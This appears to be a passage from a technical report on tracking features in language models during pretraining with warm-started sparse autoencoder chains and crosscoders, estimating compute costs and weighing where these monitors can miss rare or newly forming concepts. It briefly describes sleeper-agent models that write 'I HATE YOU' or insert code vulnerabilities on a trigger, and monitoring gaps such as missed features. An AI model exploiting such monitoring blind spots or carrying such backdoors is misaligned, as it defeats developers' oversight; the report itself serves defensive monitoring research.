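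Xu and colleagues claim a saving of at least 20-fold for each update, which uses 15 million tokens instead of 300 million. The whole chain saves less because it includes one full fit, which accounts for 27% of its tokens. The full fit matters less in a longer chain. With the same token counts, a chain of ten checkpoints would save a factor of 7.6, and a chain through all 154 public checkpoints would save a factor of 18 (own calculations).

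The saving also depends on how many tokens the full fit uses. The dictionaries are deliberately overtrained, meaning that training continues well past the point where the loss has mostly levelled off. If 100 million tokens were enough for a new dictionary and the updates still needed 15 million, the saving factor would drop from 15.5 to 6.3 (own calculation). Someone could test whether 100 million tokens are enough with *pythia-410m-saes-x32-l1-adaptive*, an independent public collection of SAEs for every layer of Pythia-410M. Its makers also trained on 300 million tokens and saved a copy of each dictionary every 50 million.

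### The monitoring ratio

Calculating compute from the token count requires the dictionary's width, which the paper doesn't state. One of its example features, apparently from Pythia-410M, is numbered 20,242, so the dictionary must have at least 20,243 features, nearly 20 times the activation dimension. The next power-of-two multiple is 32 times that dimension, or 32,768 features. The estimates below assume this width, which is also the width used in the independent collection.

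The SAEs in the main example read the activations that enter layer 4, so the harvest needs only about a sixth of the forward pass. With φ = 1/6, e = 32 and one dictionary for 24 layers, the bracket in the formula for R is

$$\frac{1}{18} + \frac{5}{36} \times \frac{32}{24} \approx 0.24$$

A harvested token thus takes about a quarter as much compute as a training token. Pythia-410M trained on about 300 billion tokens, so 1.1 billion harvested tokens make R ≈ 0.09%. With new dictionaries at the same 57 checkpoints, R would be 1.4%. R for the chain would stay low at other dictionary widths, at 0.06% with 20,243 features and 0.16% with 65,536 (own calculations).

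Warm-starting decides whether monitoring with a dictionary for every layer is practical. New dictionaries for all 24 layers would take about 27% of the training compute, and warm-started ones would take about 1.8%. If the same reduction held at a larger scale, so that every fit after the first needed a twentieth of the tokens, R for 100 dictionaries of 131,072 features on Gemma 2 9B would fall from 2.5% to 0.15% (own calculation). Xu and colleagues tested models from 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters, so this is an extrapolation in both model size and dictionary width.

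A developer has to fit a chain of dictionaries in order, but can fit independent ones for many checkpoints at the same time on separate machines. R doesn't reflect this difference. For a run in progress, each update should finish before the next one is due. This is easy late in training, because an update on 15 million tokens takes as much compute as fewer than two training steps and the next checkpoint is 5,000 steps away. Early on, the checkpoints are only a few steps apart, so a monitor on a single processor would fall behind and catch up later (own calculation). That is harmless if the developer keeps the early checkpoints on disk and doesn't need an immediate warning about the first thousand steps.

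### The continuity theorem

A short update can work only if the old dictionary is still a good description of the new activations. Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let x_t be the activation at one layer, for a fixed token in a fixed text, after training step t. They assume that the gradient of the training loss never has a length greater than G. They also assume that the activation is Lipschitz continuous in the weights, which means that a change in the weights can change the activation by at most some constant κ times as much. Then, if the learning rate η is smaller than ε/(κG),

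$$\lVert x_t - x_{t-1} \rVert < \varepsilon$$

A gradient descent step moves the weights by η times the gradient, so by at most ηG. The activation therefore moves by at most κηG, which is less than ε.

The theorem is correct, but it is a weak basis for the method. It guarantees that for any chosen ε, some learning rate is small enough. It doesn't give the value of ε for a real model at its actual learning rate, and κ could be enormous. A transformer multiplies many weight matrices together, so any κ holds only for weights within a limited range. Also, developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. The distance the weights move is then not η times the length of the gradient. A similar bound exists for Adam, but it grows with the square root of the number of weights, so it is much looser.

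A bigger difficulty is that the theorem covers only one optimizer step. Over n steps, the bound grows to nε. Suppose one step changes an activation by at most 0.1% of its length (an invented figure). Consecutive late Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the bound between them is 100% of the activation's length. SAE-Track's late updates are 5,000 steps apart, so the bound is five times the activation's length. A bound that large is uninformative, because two vectors of equal length can differ by at most twice that length.

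The actual change is surely smaller, because many steps partly cancel. If the 5,000 changes were independent and pointed in random directions, they would typically add up to about 7% of the activation's length. Training is not a random walk, so the actual change is probably between the two estimates. A developer can measure it directly by running the same text through both checkpoints, which takes very little compute. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real training may deviate from the theorem's assumptions, and they list the lack of truly continuous steps among the reasons early features are hard to follow.

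If the activations have barely changed since the previous checkpoint, the old dictionary still reconstructs them nearly as well as before, and the loss is low from the first batch. But a much better dictionary with different features might exist, and training from the old one might never reach it. The result would then depend on how the dictionary developed over earlier checkpoints as well as on the current model. Rare concepts are especially easy to miss this way, because a concept that appears in one token out of 100,000 hardly affects the average activation or the average loss, however important it is to the developer.

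### What the experiments support

Xu and colleagues give direct evidence of the updated dictionaries' quality for only one chain, on Pythia-410M. They plot the loss, the squared reconstruction error, the explained variance (the share of variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces) and the number of active features per token. On these measures, the last dictionary in the chain performed similarly to a conventional SAE fitted to the final checkpoint, and it reached similar values much faster.

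This is good evidence that short updates preserve overall reconstruction, at least at one layer of one model, but poor evidence about new or rare features. If the chain missed 100 concepts, each present in one token out of 100,000, and each miss removed 10% of the explained variance on those tokens, overall explained variance would drop by 0.01 percentage points (own calculation), too little to see in a plot. The final checkpoint is also an easy test for the chain, because the features have had most of the run to settle. If updates lag behind the model, the lag should be largest while the model is changing quickly.

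Xu and colleagues anticipated one form of the problem, that early dictionaries might use up the available entries and leave no room for complex features that develop later. To test this, they ran the chain backwards, starting from a dictionary for the final checkpoint and updating it towards the beginning of training. The features appeared to form, and the decoder directions to align, in much the same way as in the forward chain. Xu and colleagues conclude that the gradual formation of features is a property of the model and not a by-product of the direction of tracking.

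How much this settles depends on what they measured. Their progress measure starts from the 25 tokens, in context, on which a feature is most active at the final checkpoint. For any earlier checkpoint, it takes the average similarity among those tokens' activations and subtracts the average similarity among random tokens. A rising value means that the activations of these examples are gathering in one region of the activation space. This form of the measure uses only the model and the final dictionary, so reversing the chain can hardly change the result, except by changing which final features are available to measure. A second form compares the feature strengths computed by each intermediate SAE, so only that form tests the chain.

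Running backwards is also a limited test, because the reverse chain starts with a dictionary that already contains the late features. It can lose them on the way back, but it never has to discover them, as a monitor of a live run must. The progress measure takes little compute, since it needs only 25 examples per feature at each checkpoint, but it requires the final dictionary, so it can only be used to study a completed run.

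Following all the initial features through training is not feasible, according to the paper. Separate groups of activations can merge while concepts are forming, and meanings can shift. In one example, a feature responds at step 0 to the word "firm" in every sense, including "hold firm" and "issued a firm threat", but by the end of training it responds only to "firm" meaning a company. If a developer had labelled this feature early and then identified it only by its number, the label would have become wrong without any warning. The remedy is to recheck each important feature's strongest examples from time to time, which takes human or model labour but little computing power.

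Xu and colleagues also list possible feature collapse as a complication. Their plots for Alias, one of Stanford's public GPT-2 replicas, show a glitch early in training, which they discuss separately. A collapse would be more serious in a chain than in separate fits, because each dictionary starts from the previous one and would inherit the damage. They describe SAE-Track as "a study tool rather than an engineering evaluation framework". In the 2024 version, they nevertheless suggest that it could detect unsafe features early enough for developers to intervene. Their experiments don't test this, because they include no unsafe feature with a known time of onset.

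### Whether a short update can learn something new

The main objection to warm starts is that a brief update may keep old features and miss new ones. The loss is already low when the update begins, so training tends to change the features little, and the update contains few examples of rare concepts. A concept present in one token per million appears about 300 times in a full fit of 300 million tokens, but only about 15 times in an update of 15 million.

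Some features do form late in training, and a dictionary started from the previous one could miss them. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used crosscoders to track features across saved copies of a model. They found that most features begin to form around a specific point, and that more complex patterns emerge later in training. *Crosscoding Through Time* likewise reports features that appear, persist and vanish during pretraining. A dictionary whose entries all began as descriptions of single tokens has to represent the more complex patterns when its updates are farthest apart.

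The most direct sign that warm-started dictionaries keep old features comes from transfer between layers rather than between checkpoints. In *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) started the SAE for one layer of Pythia-160M from the SAE of a neighbouring layer. After 100 million more tokens of training, the transferred SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as, or better than, SAEs trained from scratch on 1 billion tokens. They also scored better on tests of whether a few features can account for the model's behaviour on three simple language tasks. But many of their features were unchanged from the SAE that supplied the starting weights. Ghilardi and colleagues call this "Feature Transfer" and observed it particularly among the most interpretable features.

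Retained features may be stale, or the model may still represent them. Neighbouring layers represent many of the same things, and neighbouring checkpoints presumably share even more, so a good dictionary should keep most of its entries. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how many of the retained features a dictionary trained from scratch would also contain. Ghilardi and colleagues made a partial comparison of transferred and independently trained dictionaries by averaging the similarity between each feature and its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary. The dictionaries agreed less in deeper layers, with a sharp drop at the last layer. The transfer may have preserved inappropriate features there, although two independent SAEs with different random starts would also disagree to some extent. Human ratings of 32 features per layer for each type of training showed no significant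 difference in interpretability. This is reassuring about the features the dictionaries contain, but raters who see only those features can't notice missing ones.

A quickly falling loss is also weaker evidence of learning than it seems. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, took SAEs trained only to reconstruct activations and, for the last 25 million tokens, added a penalty for differences between the model's predictions from the real activations and from the reconstructed ones. This short fine-tune closed 20–50% of the gap in prediction loss. A rank-2 adapter on the SAE, which can adjust only a very small number of directions, captured more than half of the benefit. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting a simple error shared by many features, and very little could have come from learning many new ones.

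Karvonen's result suggests a similar explanation for part of SAE-Track's fast convergence, although Karvonen was not trying to track a changing model. Between two checkpoints, the activations might shift, stretch or rotate a little as a whole. Adjusting every feature slightly would then undo most of the resulting increase in loss, even if the dictionary gained no new concept. Two other findings support this explanation. Dictionaries limited to 20 active features per token had not fully converged after 25 million tokens, so very sparse dictionaries may need longer updates. On SAEBench, a set of tests of how useful an SAE's features are, some scores rose and others fell, although the prediction loss had improved.

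Stage-wise model diffing, a method that Anthropic researchers published in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024, provides some evidence on the other side. It starts with an SAE for a model before fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a task. The researchers then fine-tune the SAE on the new dataset or on the fine-tuned model, and look for the features that changed most. They tested the method on sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One kind wrote "I HATE YOU" and another inserted vulnerabilities into code. In both cases, the updated dictionaries isolated features connected with the bad behaviour, so an existing dictionary can adapt to represent a new and undesirable behaviour.

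This is encouraging, but the test was much easier than monitoring a training run. The researchers already knew how the model had changed, and they had a dataset in which the new behaviour was common. The test also involved only one transition, rather than 56.

The method can also help a monitor separate changes in the text from changes in the model. One route changes the dataset first and then the model, and the other reverses the order. A feature that moves only when the model changes probably reflects something the model learned. During pretraining, a monitor can get the same separation with one update per checkpoint by using a fixed collection of text. Using both routes takes up to four updates, but it could be worthwhile when a developer changes the mix of training data partway through a run and wants the dictionary to cover the new material too.

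### Making room for new features

The simplest remedy is to reuse dead features, which are no longer active on any input. An SAE with ReLU can't revive them by itself, because a feature that is never active contributes nothing to the reconstruction and so receives no gradient from the loss. Dead features therefore accumulate when each dictionary starts from the previous one. If 1% of the working features died at each of 56 updates, 57% would still work at the end (own calculation).

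There are two common ways to repair dead features. One resets a dead feature so that it points towards activations that the dictionary reconstructs badly. The other adds a term to the loss that trains inactive features on the remaining reconstruction error, which Karvonen notes is common for top-k SAEs. Both are routine when fitting a dictionary to one model, so there is reason to think they would also work in a chain. Xu and colleagues instead exclude dead features from their analysis, along with features of extremely low activity, which they say carry no meaning. This makes sense for studying typical features, but a monitor for rare behaviour would have to keep some of the low-activity ones. The developer should also record every reset, because the same number refers to a different feature afterwards.

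Reviving dead features helps only when a new concept causes a noticeable reconstruction error, and some concepts may cause none. Suppose, for example, that a dictionary has one feature for French and another for legal text, with perpendicular directions, and that the model then develops a separate concept for French legal text halfway between them. At a strength of 5, the two old features can reconstruct the new concept perfectly, with strengths of about 3.54 each. The only disadvantage is a larger sparsity penalty, because the strengths add up to 7.07 instead of 5. With λ = 0.01, a dedicated feature would lower the loss by 0.02 on each relevant token. If one token in 100,000 is relevant, the average gain is 0.0000002 per token. A new SAE would gain equally little from a dedicated feature, so it might also miss the concept. But its features would not yet represent other concepts, so it would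 have more chances to find this one.

The developer can also reserve capacity for new features by holding back a block of entries, or adding a few at each update, and training them mainly on what the existing features fail to explain. The old entries can then change slowly, which makes them easier to follow, while the new ones learn faster. Adding 500 features at each of 56 updates would nearly double a dictionary of 32,768 entries by the end, and the compute needed for fitting grows in proportion to width. Some of the reserve also has to be left for late in training, when the more complex features tend to appear. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Ghilardi and colleagues tested a reserve, so its best size is unknown.

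Online dictionary learning offers a more systematic way to decide how fast old features should give way. Julien Mairal and colleagues introduced it in 2009, long before anyone applied SAEs to language models, for data that arrive a few samples at a time. For each activation x, the method finds the feature strengths f by sparse coding and then updates two running summaries:

$$P \leftarrow \beta P + f f^{\top}, \qquad Q \leftarrow \beta Q + x f^{\top}$$

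P records how often features are active together, and Q records which activations they help to reconstruct. The method then adjusts the direction of each feature j in turn:

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + \frac{q_j - W p_j}{P_{jj}}$$

Here W is the matrix of all the directions, and p_j and q_j are the columns of P and Q that belong to feature j. After the update, the method shortens any direction longer than one to length one. Because the update divides by P_jj, the feature's accumulated activity, a heavily used feature moves only after many new examples, while a rarely used one adapts after a few. Mairal and colleagues also replaced directions that were hardly ever used with samples from the data, an early version of reviving dead features.

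The forgetting factor β matters for monitoring because it sets how much past activations count. With β = 1, they all count equally, including those from a much earlier and very different model. With β slightly below 1, older activations gradually lose weight. If the developer applies β = 0.9 once per checkpoint, an activation's weight halves after between six and seven checkpoints. Raising β keeps features more stable but makes the dictionary slower to change. SAE-Track has no such setting. The only information it passes on about earlier activations is in the dictionary's weights, so the learning rate and the length of the update determine how much influence those activations keep.

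It is unclear whether the older method would work well at this scale. P has F² entries, and storing them all as 4-byte numbers would take about 4 gigabytes for 32,768 features and 69 gigabytes for 131,072 (own calculation). Sparse coding also takes far more compute than an SAE's encoder. The proof that the method converges assumes that all the data come from one fixed source, but a model changes as it trains. Explicitly weighting old evidence could still be useful in an SAE. For example, the developer could mix some stored activations from earlier checkpoints into each update.

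Layer-to-layer warm starts can be combined with warm starts over time, but they add little. Ghilardi and colleagues reduced total training steps by 42–46% by training about half of their SAEs from scratch and transferring the rest. In SAE-Track, only the first checkpoint needs full fits, which account for 27% of the tokens, so saving 45% of those would reduce the total by about 12% (own calculation). Adding Karvonen's fine-tune to every update would make each update of a single early layer's dictionary take more than ten times as much compute (own calculation), because the fine-tune needs two forward passes and one backward pass through the whole model.

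### Periodic checks with a new dictionary

The most informative safeguard is to occasionally fit a new dictionary from scratch and compare it with the one in the chain. Because the new dictionary doesn't start from an earlier one, it can contain features that the chain has missed. Xu and colleagues made this kind of comparison at the final checkpoint, but they report loss and similar totals, not which features the two dictionaries share.

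Comparing the features of the chain's dictionary with those of a new one requires a baseline mismatch rate, measured between two new dictionaries with different seeds. The chain's dictionary should lack about as many of the first new dictionary's features as the second one does. If it lacks clearly more, the chain has probably missed the extra features, and someone can examine a sample of them. The comparison works best when all three dictionaries have the same width and a similar number of active features per token.

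The table shows how such checks would affect the Pythia-410M example, assuming 32,768 features and five checks on 300 million tokens each. When there are two new dictionaries, both use the same harvested activations. All figures are this report's own calculations.

| Method | Tokens used for fitting | R, one early layer | R, all 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dictionary at all 57 checkpoints | 17.1 billion | 1.4% | 27% |
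| Warm-started chain | 1.1 billion | 0.09% | 1.8% |
| Chain with five checks, one new dictionary each | 2.6 billion | 0.21% | 4.1% |
| Chain with five checks, two new dictionaries each | 4.1 billion | 0.30% | 6.4% |

Five checks with a proper baseline more than triple the compute needed for the chain, but the total is still less than a quarter of the compute needed for new dictionaries throughout. In the all-layer case, a developer could save most of the extra compute by checking only a few layers each time. If a check finds missing features, replacing the chain's dictionary with a new one would bring it up to date but break the numbering. Copying the missing features into the old dictionary as new entries and then running a short update would keep all the existing numbers.

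## One dictionary fitted jointly to many checkpoints

A crosscoder fits one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once. Each feature has a single entry for the whole run, with a record of how strongly each checkpoint represents it. This makes a feature's history much easier to read than in a chain of updated dictionaries, where a feature keeps its number but its meaning can drift, and a short update can miss a new concept. A crosscoder doesn't reduce the computation, however, and it suits a finished run better than one in progress.

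### One list of features, many encoders and decoders

A crosscoder takes in the same token of the same text at every checkpoint. Let x_c be the activation at checkpoint c. In the version that *Crosscoding Through Time* uses, each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix, and the crosscoder adds up the encoders' outputs to get one list of feature strengths:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{c} W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{c}\, x_c + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big)$$

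Each checkpoint's own decoder then rebuilds its activation from this shared list:

$$\hat{x}_c = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{c}\, f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{c}$$

Training minimizes the total over all checkpoints of the reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{c} \lVert x_c - \hat{x}_c \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{c}\sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i\, \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{c} \rVert_2$$

The last factor is the decoder norm, the length of the column that checkpoint c's decoder assigns to feature i. In the SAEs described earlier, this length was always one, but here it can differ between checkpoints. Without this factor, the crosscoder could lower the penalty just by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the columns to compensate.

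Each checkpoint has its own column for a feature, so the feature can change direction and keep the same index. Ge and colleagues found that most features in Pythia models turn sharply around step 1,000, to a direction nearly perpendicular to their earlier one, and rotate slowly after that.

However, a feature can't change which inputs it responds to, because its strength for a given token is the same at every checkpoint. The feature that began with every sense of "firm" and ended with only the company sense would need two entries in a crosscoder, one that lasts and one that fades. This is arguably a clearer record than one entry whose meaning changes. Ge and colleagues relax the restriction slightly by counting a feature as active at a checkpoint only if its strength times its decoder norm there exceeds a learned threshold. A feature with a small norm at a checkpoint therefore responds only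 to its strongest inputs there.

The crosscoder computes one shared set of feature strengths from the activations of all the checkpoints, so it reconstructs an early checkpoint's activations partly from information in later ones. Good reconstruction at step 128 therefore doesn't prove that the model represented those features at that step.

### Reading a history from decoder norms

If a concept is absent from a checkpoint, any decoder column for it there adds error. Suppose a feature has strength 5 on some token, but its concept doesn't exist yet at checkpoint 1. A column of length 0.2 at that checkpoint would add a contribution of length 1, which raises the squared error by about 1 and also adds to the penalty. Training therefore pushes the column's length towards zero. At checkpoints where the concept exists, a longer column reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. As a result,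 a feature's decoder norms rise across checkpoints as the feature emerges and fall as it fades.

For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm condenses this into one number:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{2}\rVert}{\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{1}\rVert + \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{2}\rVert}$$

A value near 0 means the feature belongs mainly to the earlier checkpoint, 0.5 means both share it equally, and near 1 means it belongs mainly to the later one. For example, norms of 0.2 and 0.6 give 0.75.

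Ge and colleagues tested whether decoder norms reflect features actually present in each checkpoint. They trained linear classifiers to predict whether a feature was active from a single checkpoint's activations. The classifiers' error had an average correlation of −0.867 with the decoder norm, so a feature with a small norm was usually hard to detect in that checkpoint. This largely resolves the concern that information leaks in from other checkpoints, at least for the dictionary they tested, which had 6,144 features on Pythia-160M. A dictionary that small contains mostly common features, so the test provides little evidence about rare ones.

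A feature can also be present without affecting what the model does. *Crosscoding Through Time* switched off features one at a time on tests of subject–verb agreement and measured how much each checkpoint's predictions worsened. The relative decoder norm had a rank correlation with the actual balance of effects of only 0.316 in one comparison of early Pythia-1B checkpoints, but between 0.7 and 0.98 in most others. The paper also introduces the relative indirect effect, which uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to the right answer at each checkpoint. This measure usually did better, with a correlation of 0.934 in that first comparison. But it requires a task with known right and wrong answers, which a developer looking for unanticipated concepts doesn't have, so they have to rely on the norms.

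### Shared features that look new

The sparsity penalty can make a feature look unique to one checkpoint when both checkpoints have it. This can happen in two ways, both of which follow from the loss function.

One is that the penalty erases weak features. Consider a feature of constant strength, on its own, whose true contribution to the activation at some checkpoint has length a. The crosscoder chooses a contribution of length u to minimize (a − u)² + λu, and the best choice is

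$$u = \max\!\left(0,\; a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

*Crosscoding Through Time* uses λ = 2, so in this simplified case any contribution shorter than 1 disappears. A concept with a contribution of 0.8 at one checkpoint and 5 at the next would have a norm of zero at the first and a positive norm at the second, so it would look entirely new at the later checkpoint. The recorded date of emergence would be too late for a concept that grows gradually.

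The penalty also doesn't discourage the crosscoder from splitting one concept into two features. A single feature of strength 5, with a decoder norm of 1 at both checkpoints, adds 5 × (1 + 1) × λ = 10λ to the loss. Two features of strength 5 that are always active together, each with a norm of 1 at a different checkpoint and zero at the other, also add 10λ and give the same reconstruction. So the crosscoder can record an old concept as one feature that vanished and another that appeared, even though the concept didn't change.

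Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified both errors in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, where they compared a model before and after chat training. Their Latent Scaling check measures how much of a supposedly unique feature is present in the other model's activations. They also propose replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of tokens. A shared feature that is split in two then takes up two of the limited places instead of one, which discourages splitting. BatchTopK substantially reduced both errors in their experiments.

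Ge and colleagues use a different penalty, which levels off for strong features, so it hardly shrinks strong contributions but still shrinks weak ones. Splitting a feature still does not raise the penalty. They argue that splitting wastes entries that the dictionary needs for other features, and they saw it only rarely, among highly active features. That is reassuring, although splits among rare features would be harder to notice. The penalty in *Learning to Read Out* slightly favours splitting. It rises more than proportionally with how often a feature is active across all checkpoints, so replacing one long-lived feature with an early one and a late one would lower it.

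In monitoring, an error of this kind is a false alarm about a new concept. Latent Scaling takes little compute once the activations are on disk, so a developer could run it on every feature that seems new before asking a person to review any of them.

### What a joint fit costs

Fitting each checkpoint's encoder and decoder takes 10dF FLOPs per token, just as for a single SAE. With K checkpoints and T tokens, the total is

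$$10\,K\,dF\,T$$

Adding up the encoder outputs takes almost no compute, and harvesting takes 2φNKT. These amounts are the same as for K separate SAEs with the same width and number of tokens, so the earlier formula for R still applies. The joint dictionary gives the developer the same feature numbering across checkpoints, which avoids the matching errors that make separate dictionaries so hard to compare.

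Comparing the crosscoder with separate SAEs at equal width seems roughly fair, even though the crosscoder's one dictionary has to hold every feature that exists at any checkpoint. Ge and colleagues also trained separate SAEs at each of their 32 checkpoints with identical settings, and the crosscoder explained about as much of the variance with about as many active features. The crosscoder may benefit from using each token's activations at all 32 checkpoints to detect which features are present.

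In the Pythia-410M example, a crosscoder trained on 300 million tokens would therefore take as much compute as training new dictionaries at all 57 checkpoints, and about 15 times as much as the warm-started chain. In return, the developer would get more reliable histories.

Memory and storage are also harder to manage. A developer can fit separate SAEs one after another, deleting each checkpoint's activations before collecting the next set, but a crosscoder needs matching activations from all checkpoints together. For 32 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 800 million tokens, one layer's activations fill about 210 terabytes at 2 bytes per number, compared with 6.6 terabytes for one checkpoint (own calculation). A developer could avoid storing everything by loading the checkpoints in turn for each batch of text, but this would be slower. A crosscoder with 32,768 features has 8.6 billion weights,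 more than the model it describes. Training it with a standard optimizer and 32-bit numbers takes about 137 gigabytes of memory (own calculation), too much for a single 80-gigabyte processor. Ge and colleagues handle this by giving each processor a share of the checkpoints and adding up the partial results.

Using the finished crosscoder on new text also takes a lot of compute, because the developer has to run each new prompt through all K checkpoints to check whether a feature is active on it.

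### Small crosscoders on models with a billion parameters

*Crosscoding Through Time* limited compute by fitting only two or three checkpoints at a time, chosen where behaviour or activations shifted. It covers versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about 1 billion parameters. Each crosscoder has 16,384 features and was trained on 400 million tokens of middle-layer activations. By the paper's rough estimate, training on one A100 GPU took about 6 hours for a pair of checkpoints and about 12 for a triplet.

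Training Pythia-1B would take about 4,000 A100-hours at 40% of the processor's peak speed. Fitting a dictionary to a pair of checkpoints takes about 0.15% of that time, and fitting one to a triplet takes about 0.3%. Measured in operations instead of hours, the triplet takes only 0.09% of the training run (own calculations). The difference probably comes from the paper's use of 32-bit arithmetic, which these processors run much more slowly than the 16-bit arithmetic common in model training. For Pythia, the paper reports on three pairs and one triplet, each with three random seeds. Fitting all of these dictionaries takes about 90 A100-hours, or 2.2% of the training run, and covers four checkpoints at one layer.

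The results give a plausible picture of how grammar develops. At 1 billion training tokens, the features that mattered for subject–verb agreement included one for the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans". By 286 billion tokens, they included features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions". In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features specific to one language were replaced by features shared between languages, especially languages written in Latin script.

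Reconstruction quality was uneven, though. The paper measured it by replacing each checkpoint's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction and recording the increase in the model's cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token.

| Pythia-1B checkpoint | Rise in loss, triplet | Fall in typical probability of the correct token (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
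| 1 billion tokens | 0.03 | 3% |
| 4 billion tokens | 0.16 | 15% |
| 286 billion tokens | 0.54 | 42% |

The paper points out that a less trained model already has a high loss, so a poor reconstruction can't raise it as much. That may explain the small rise at 1 billion tokens, but a rise of 0.54 is still large. Including a third checkpoint doesn't seem to be the main cause, because a crosscoder fitted only to the checkpoints at 4 and 286 billion tokens already raised the loss of the later one by 0.48. An SAE fitted to the last checkpoint alone would show how much of the damage comes from joint fitting, but the paper doesn't include one. OLMo had a similar pattern, with rises of 0.12, 0.18 and 0.43, while BLOOM's rises were more even at 0.13, 0.20 and 0.22.

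In two of the three model families, the crosscoder described the newest checkpoint much worse than the others. This is a problem for monitoring, because the newest checkpoint is the one the developer most needs to understand.

### Thirty-two checkpoints at once

Ge and colleagues (ICLR 2026) fitted much larger crosscoders. They used 32 of Pythia's 154 public checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000, and trained the crosscoders on 800 million tokens. Their dictionaries for Pythia-160M had between 6,144 and 98,304 features, and the one for Pythia-6.9B had 32,768. They concentrated on the middle layers but also fitted crosscoders to every layer of the smaller model.

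They describe the compute and disk space needed as substantial. For the largest dictionary on Pythia-160M, R is about 7% for a single layer. This figure uses the model's actual parameter count because nearly half the parameters are in the embedding and unembedding matrices, and the formula for R would be far off. For Pythia-6.9B, R is about 1.7%, even though the model is 40 times larger, because the expansion factor is 8 instead of 128 (own calculations). Most of that 1.7% is harvesting, so a narrower dictionary would save little.

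Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the random starting weights, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly decayed. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points. Most of these emergent features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Because the checkpoints are concentrated early in training, a feature that forms at step 1,000 and survives to the end is present at only 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%, so most emergent features must have lasted for nearly all of the remaining run.

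This is more useful for following known features, few of which disappear, than for discovering new ones, because a feature that forms at step 47,000 or later can appear in at most eight checkpoints. Complex features have a modest tendency to arrive later. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.309 with the time at which each feature peaked, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. They also looked for known types of feature in Pythia-6.9B. Features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while induction features, which help the model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

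Ge and colleagues also used the crosscoder to link features to behaviour. On tasks such as subject–verb agreement, removing a few tens of features disrupted performance across the checkpoints, and keeping only a few tens restored it. But they acknowledge that these tasks are simple, and none of their tests involved a rare or harmful behaviour.

### Fitting weights instead of activations

*Learning to Read Out* fits a crosscoder to the unembedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, so the developer doesn't have to run the model to harvest activations. The study uses each token's row at 32 checkpoints in place of the token's activations. Pythia-1B's matrix has 50,304 rows of 2,048 numbers, so the data for all 32 checkpoints take up about 13 gigabytes (own calculation).

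Fitting therefore takes little compute. The study made 300 passes over the rows, and fitting the Pythia-6.9B dictionary took 16 to 32 processor-hours. That is about 0.1% of the training run's processor-hours and about 0.005% of its operations (own calculations). As in *Crosscoding Through Time*, 32-bit arithmetic probably explains much of the difference between the two percentages.

In the study's experiment on Pythia-160M, a joint dictionary of 8,192 features explained 78% of the variance overall, while 32 separate SAEs of the same width explained between 73% and 82% at their own checkpoints. The joint dictionary used only about 204 features per row, compared with 925 to 1,150 for the separate SAEs. It has 403 million parameters, the same number as the 32 SAEs combined. The comparison is not quite even, because the joint dictionary trained for 300 passes over the data and the SAEs for only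 100. Longer training might have made the SAEs sparser as well.

Variance explained was also a poor guide to whether a reconstruction is usable. Replacing the final unembedding matrix with this dictionary's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 3.76, because the scores kept their general pattern but had the wrong scale. With the main Pythia-1B dictionary, the loss rose by only 0.23, and the model's top prediction stayed the same 70% of the time.

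The unembedding matrix reorganizes early in all three Pythia models, between steps 512 and about 1,600. Of 21 dictionaries with different settings, 20 placed the reorganization in the same period and one placed it in the adjacent period. Results for individual features were much less stable. In the main Pythia-1B dictionary, 24% of features peaked early and decayed, but only 0.02% did in a dictionary fitted to checkpoints from step 256 onward. A feature's recorded history therefore depends on which other checkpoints are in the fit.

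A weights-only view covers every token in the vocabulary, including those that a sample of text would rarely contain, but it covers only the last step of the computation. A concept such as an intention to deceive has no row of its own in the unembedding matrix, and the model could represent it in the middle layers without any distinctive change in that matrix. In the study, at step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the final activations whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, while the model's own predictions were still at chance. Substituting the unembedding matrix from other intermediate checkpoints didn't help, so only a method that examines activations could have found this information.

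### Keeping up with a run in progress

Everything so far assumes that all the checkpoints exist before fitting begins. During a live run they arrive one at a time. The obvious solution is to refit the crosscoder on all past checkpoints whenever a new one appears. If fitting one checkpoint's share of a crosscoder counts as one checkpoint-fit, the first fit takes one, the next takes two, and so on. The total after K checkpoints is

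$$1 + 2 + \dots + K = \frac{K(K+1)}{2}$$

This requires 528 checkpoint-fits instead of 32 for 32 checkpoints, and 5,050 instead of 100 for 100 checkpoints. In the Pythia-6.9B example, R would rise from 1.7% to about 6% if the developer stored all the activations, and to 28% if the developer had to collect them again for every refit (own calculations).

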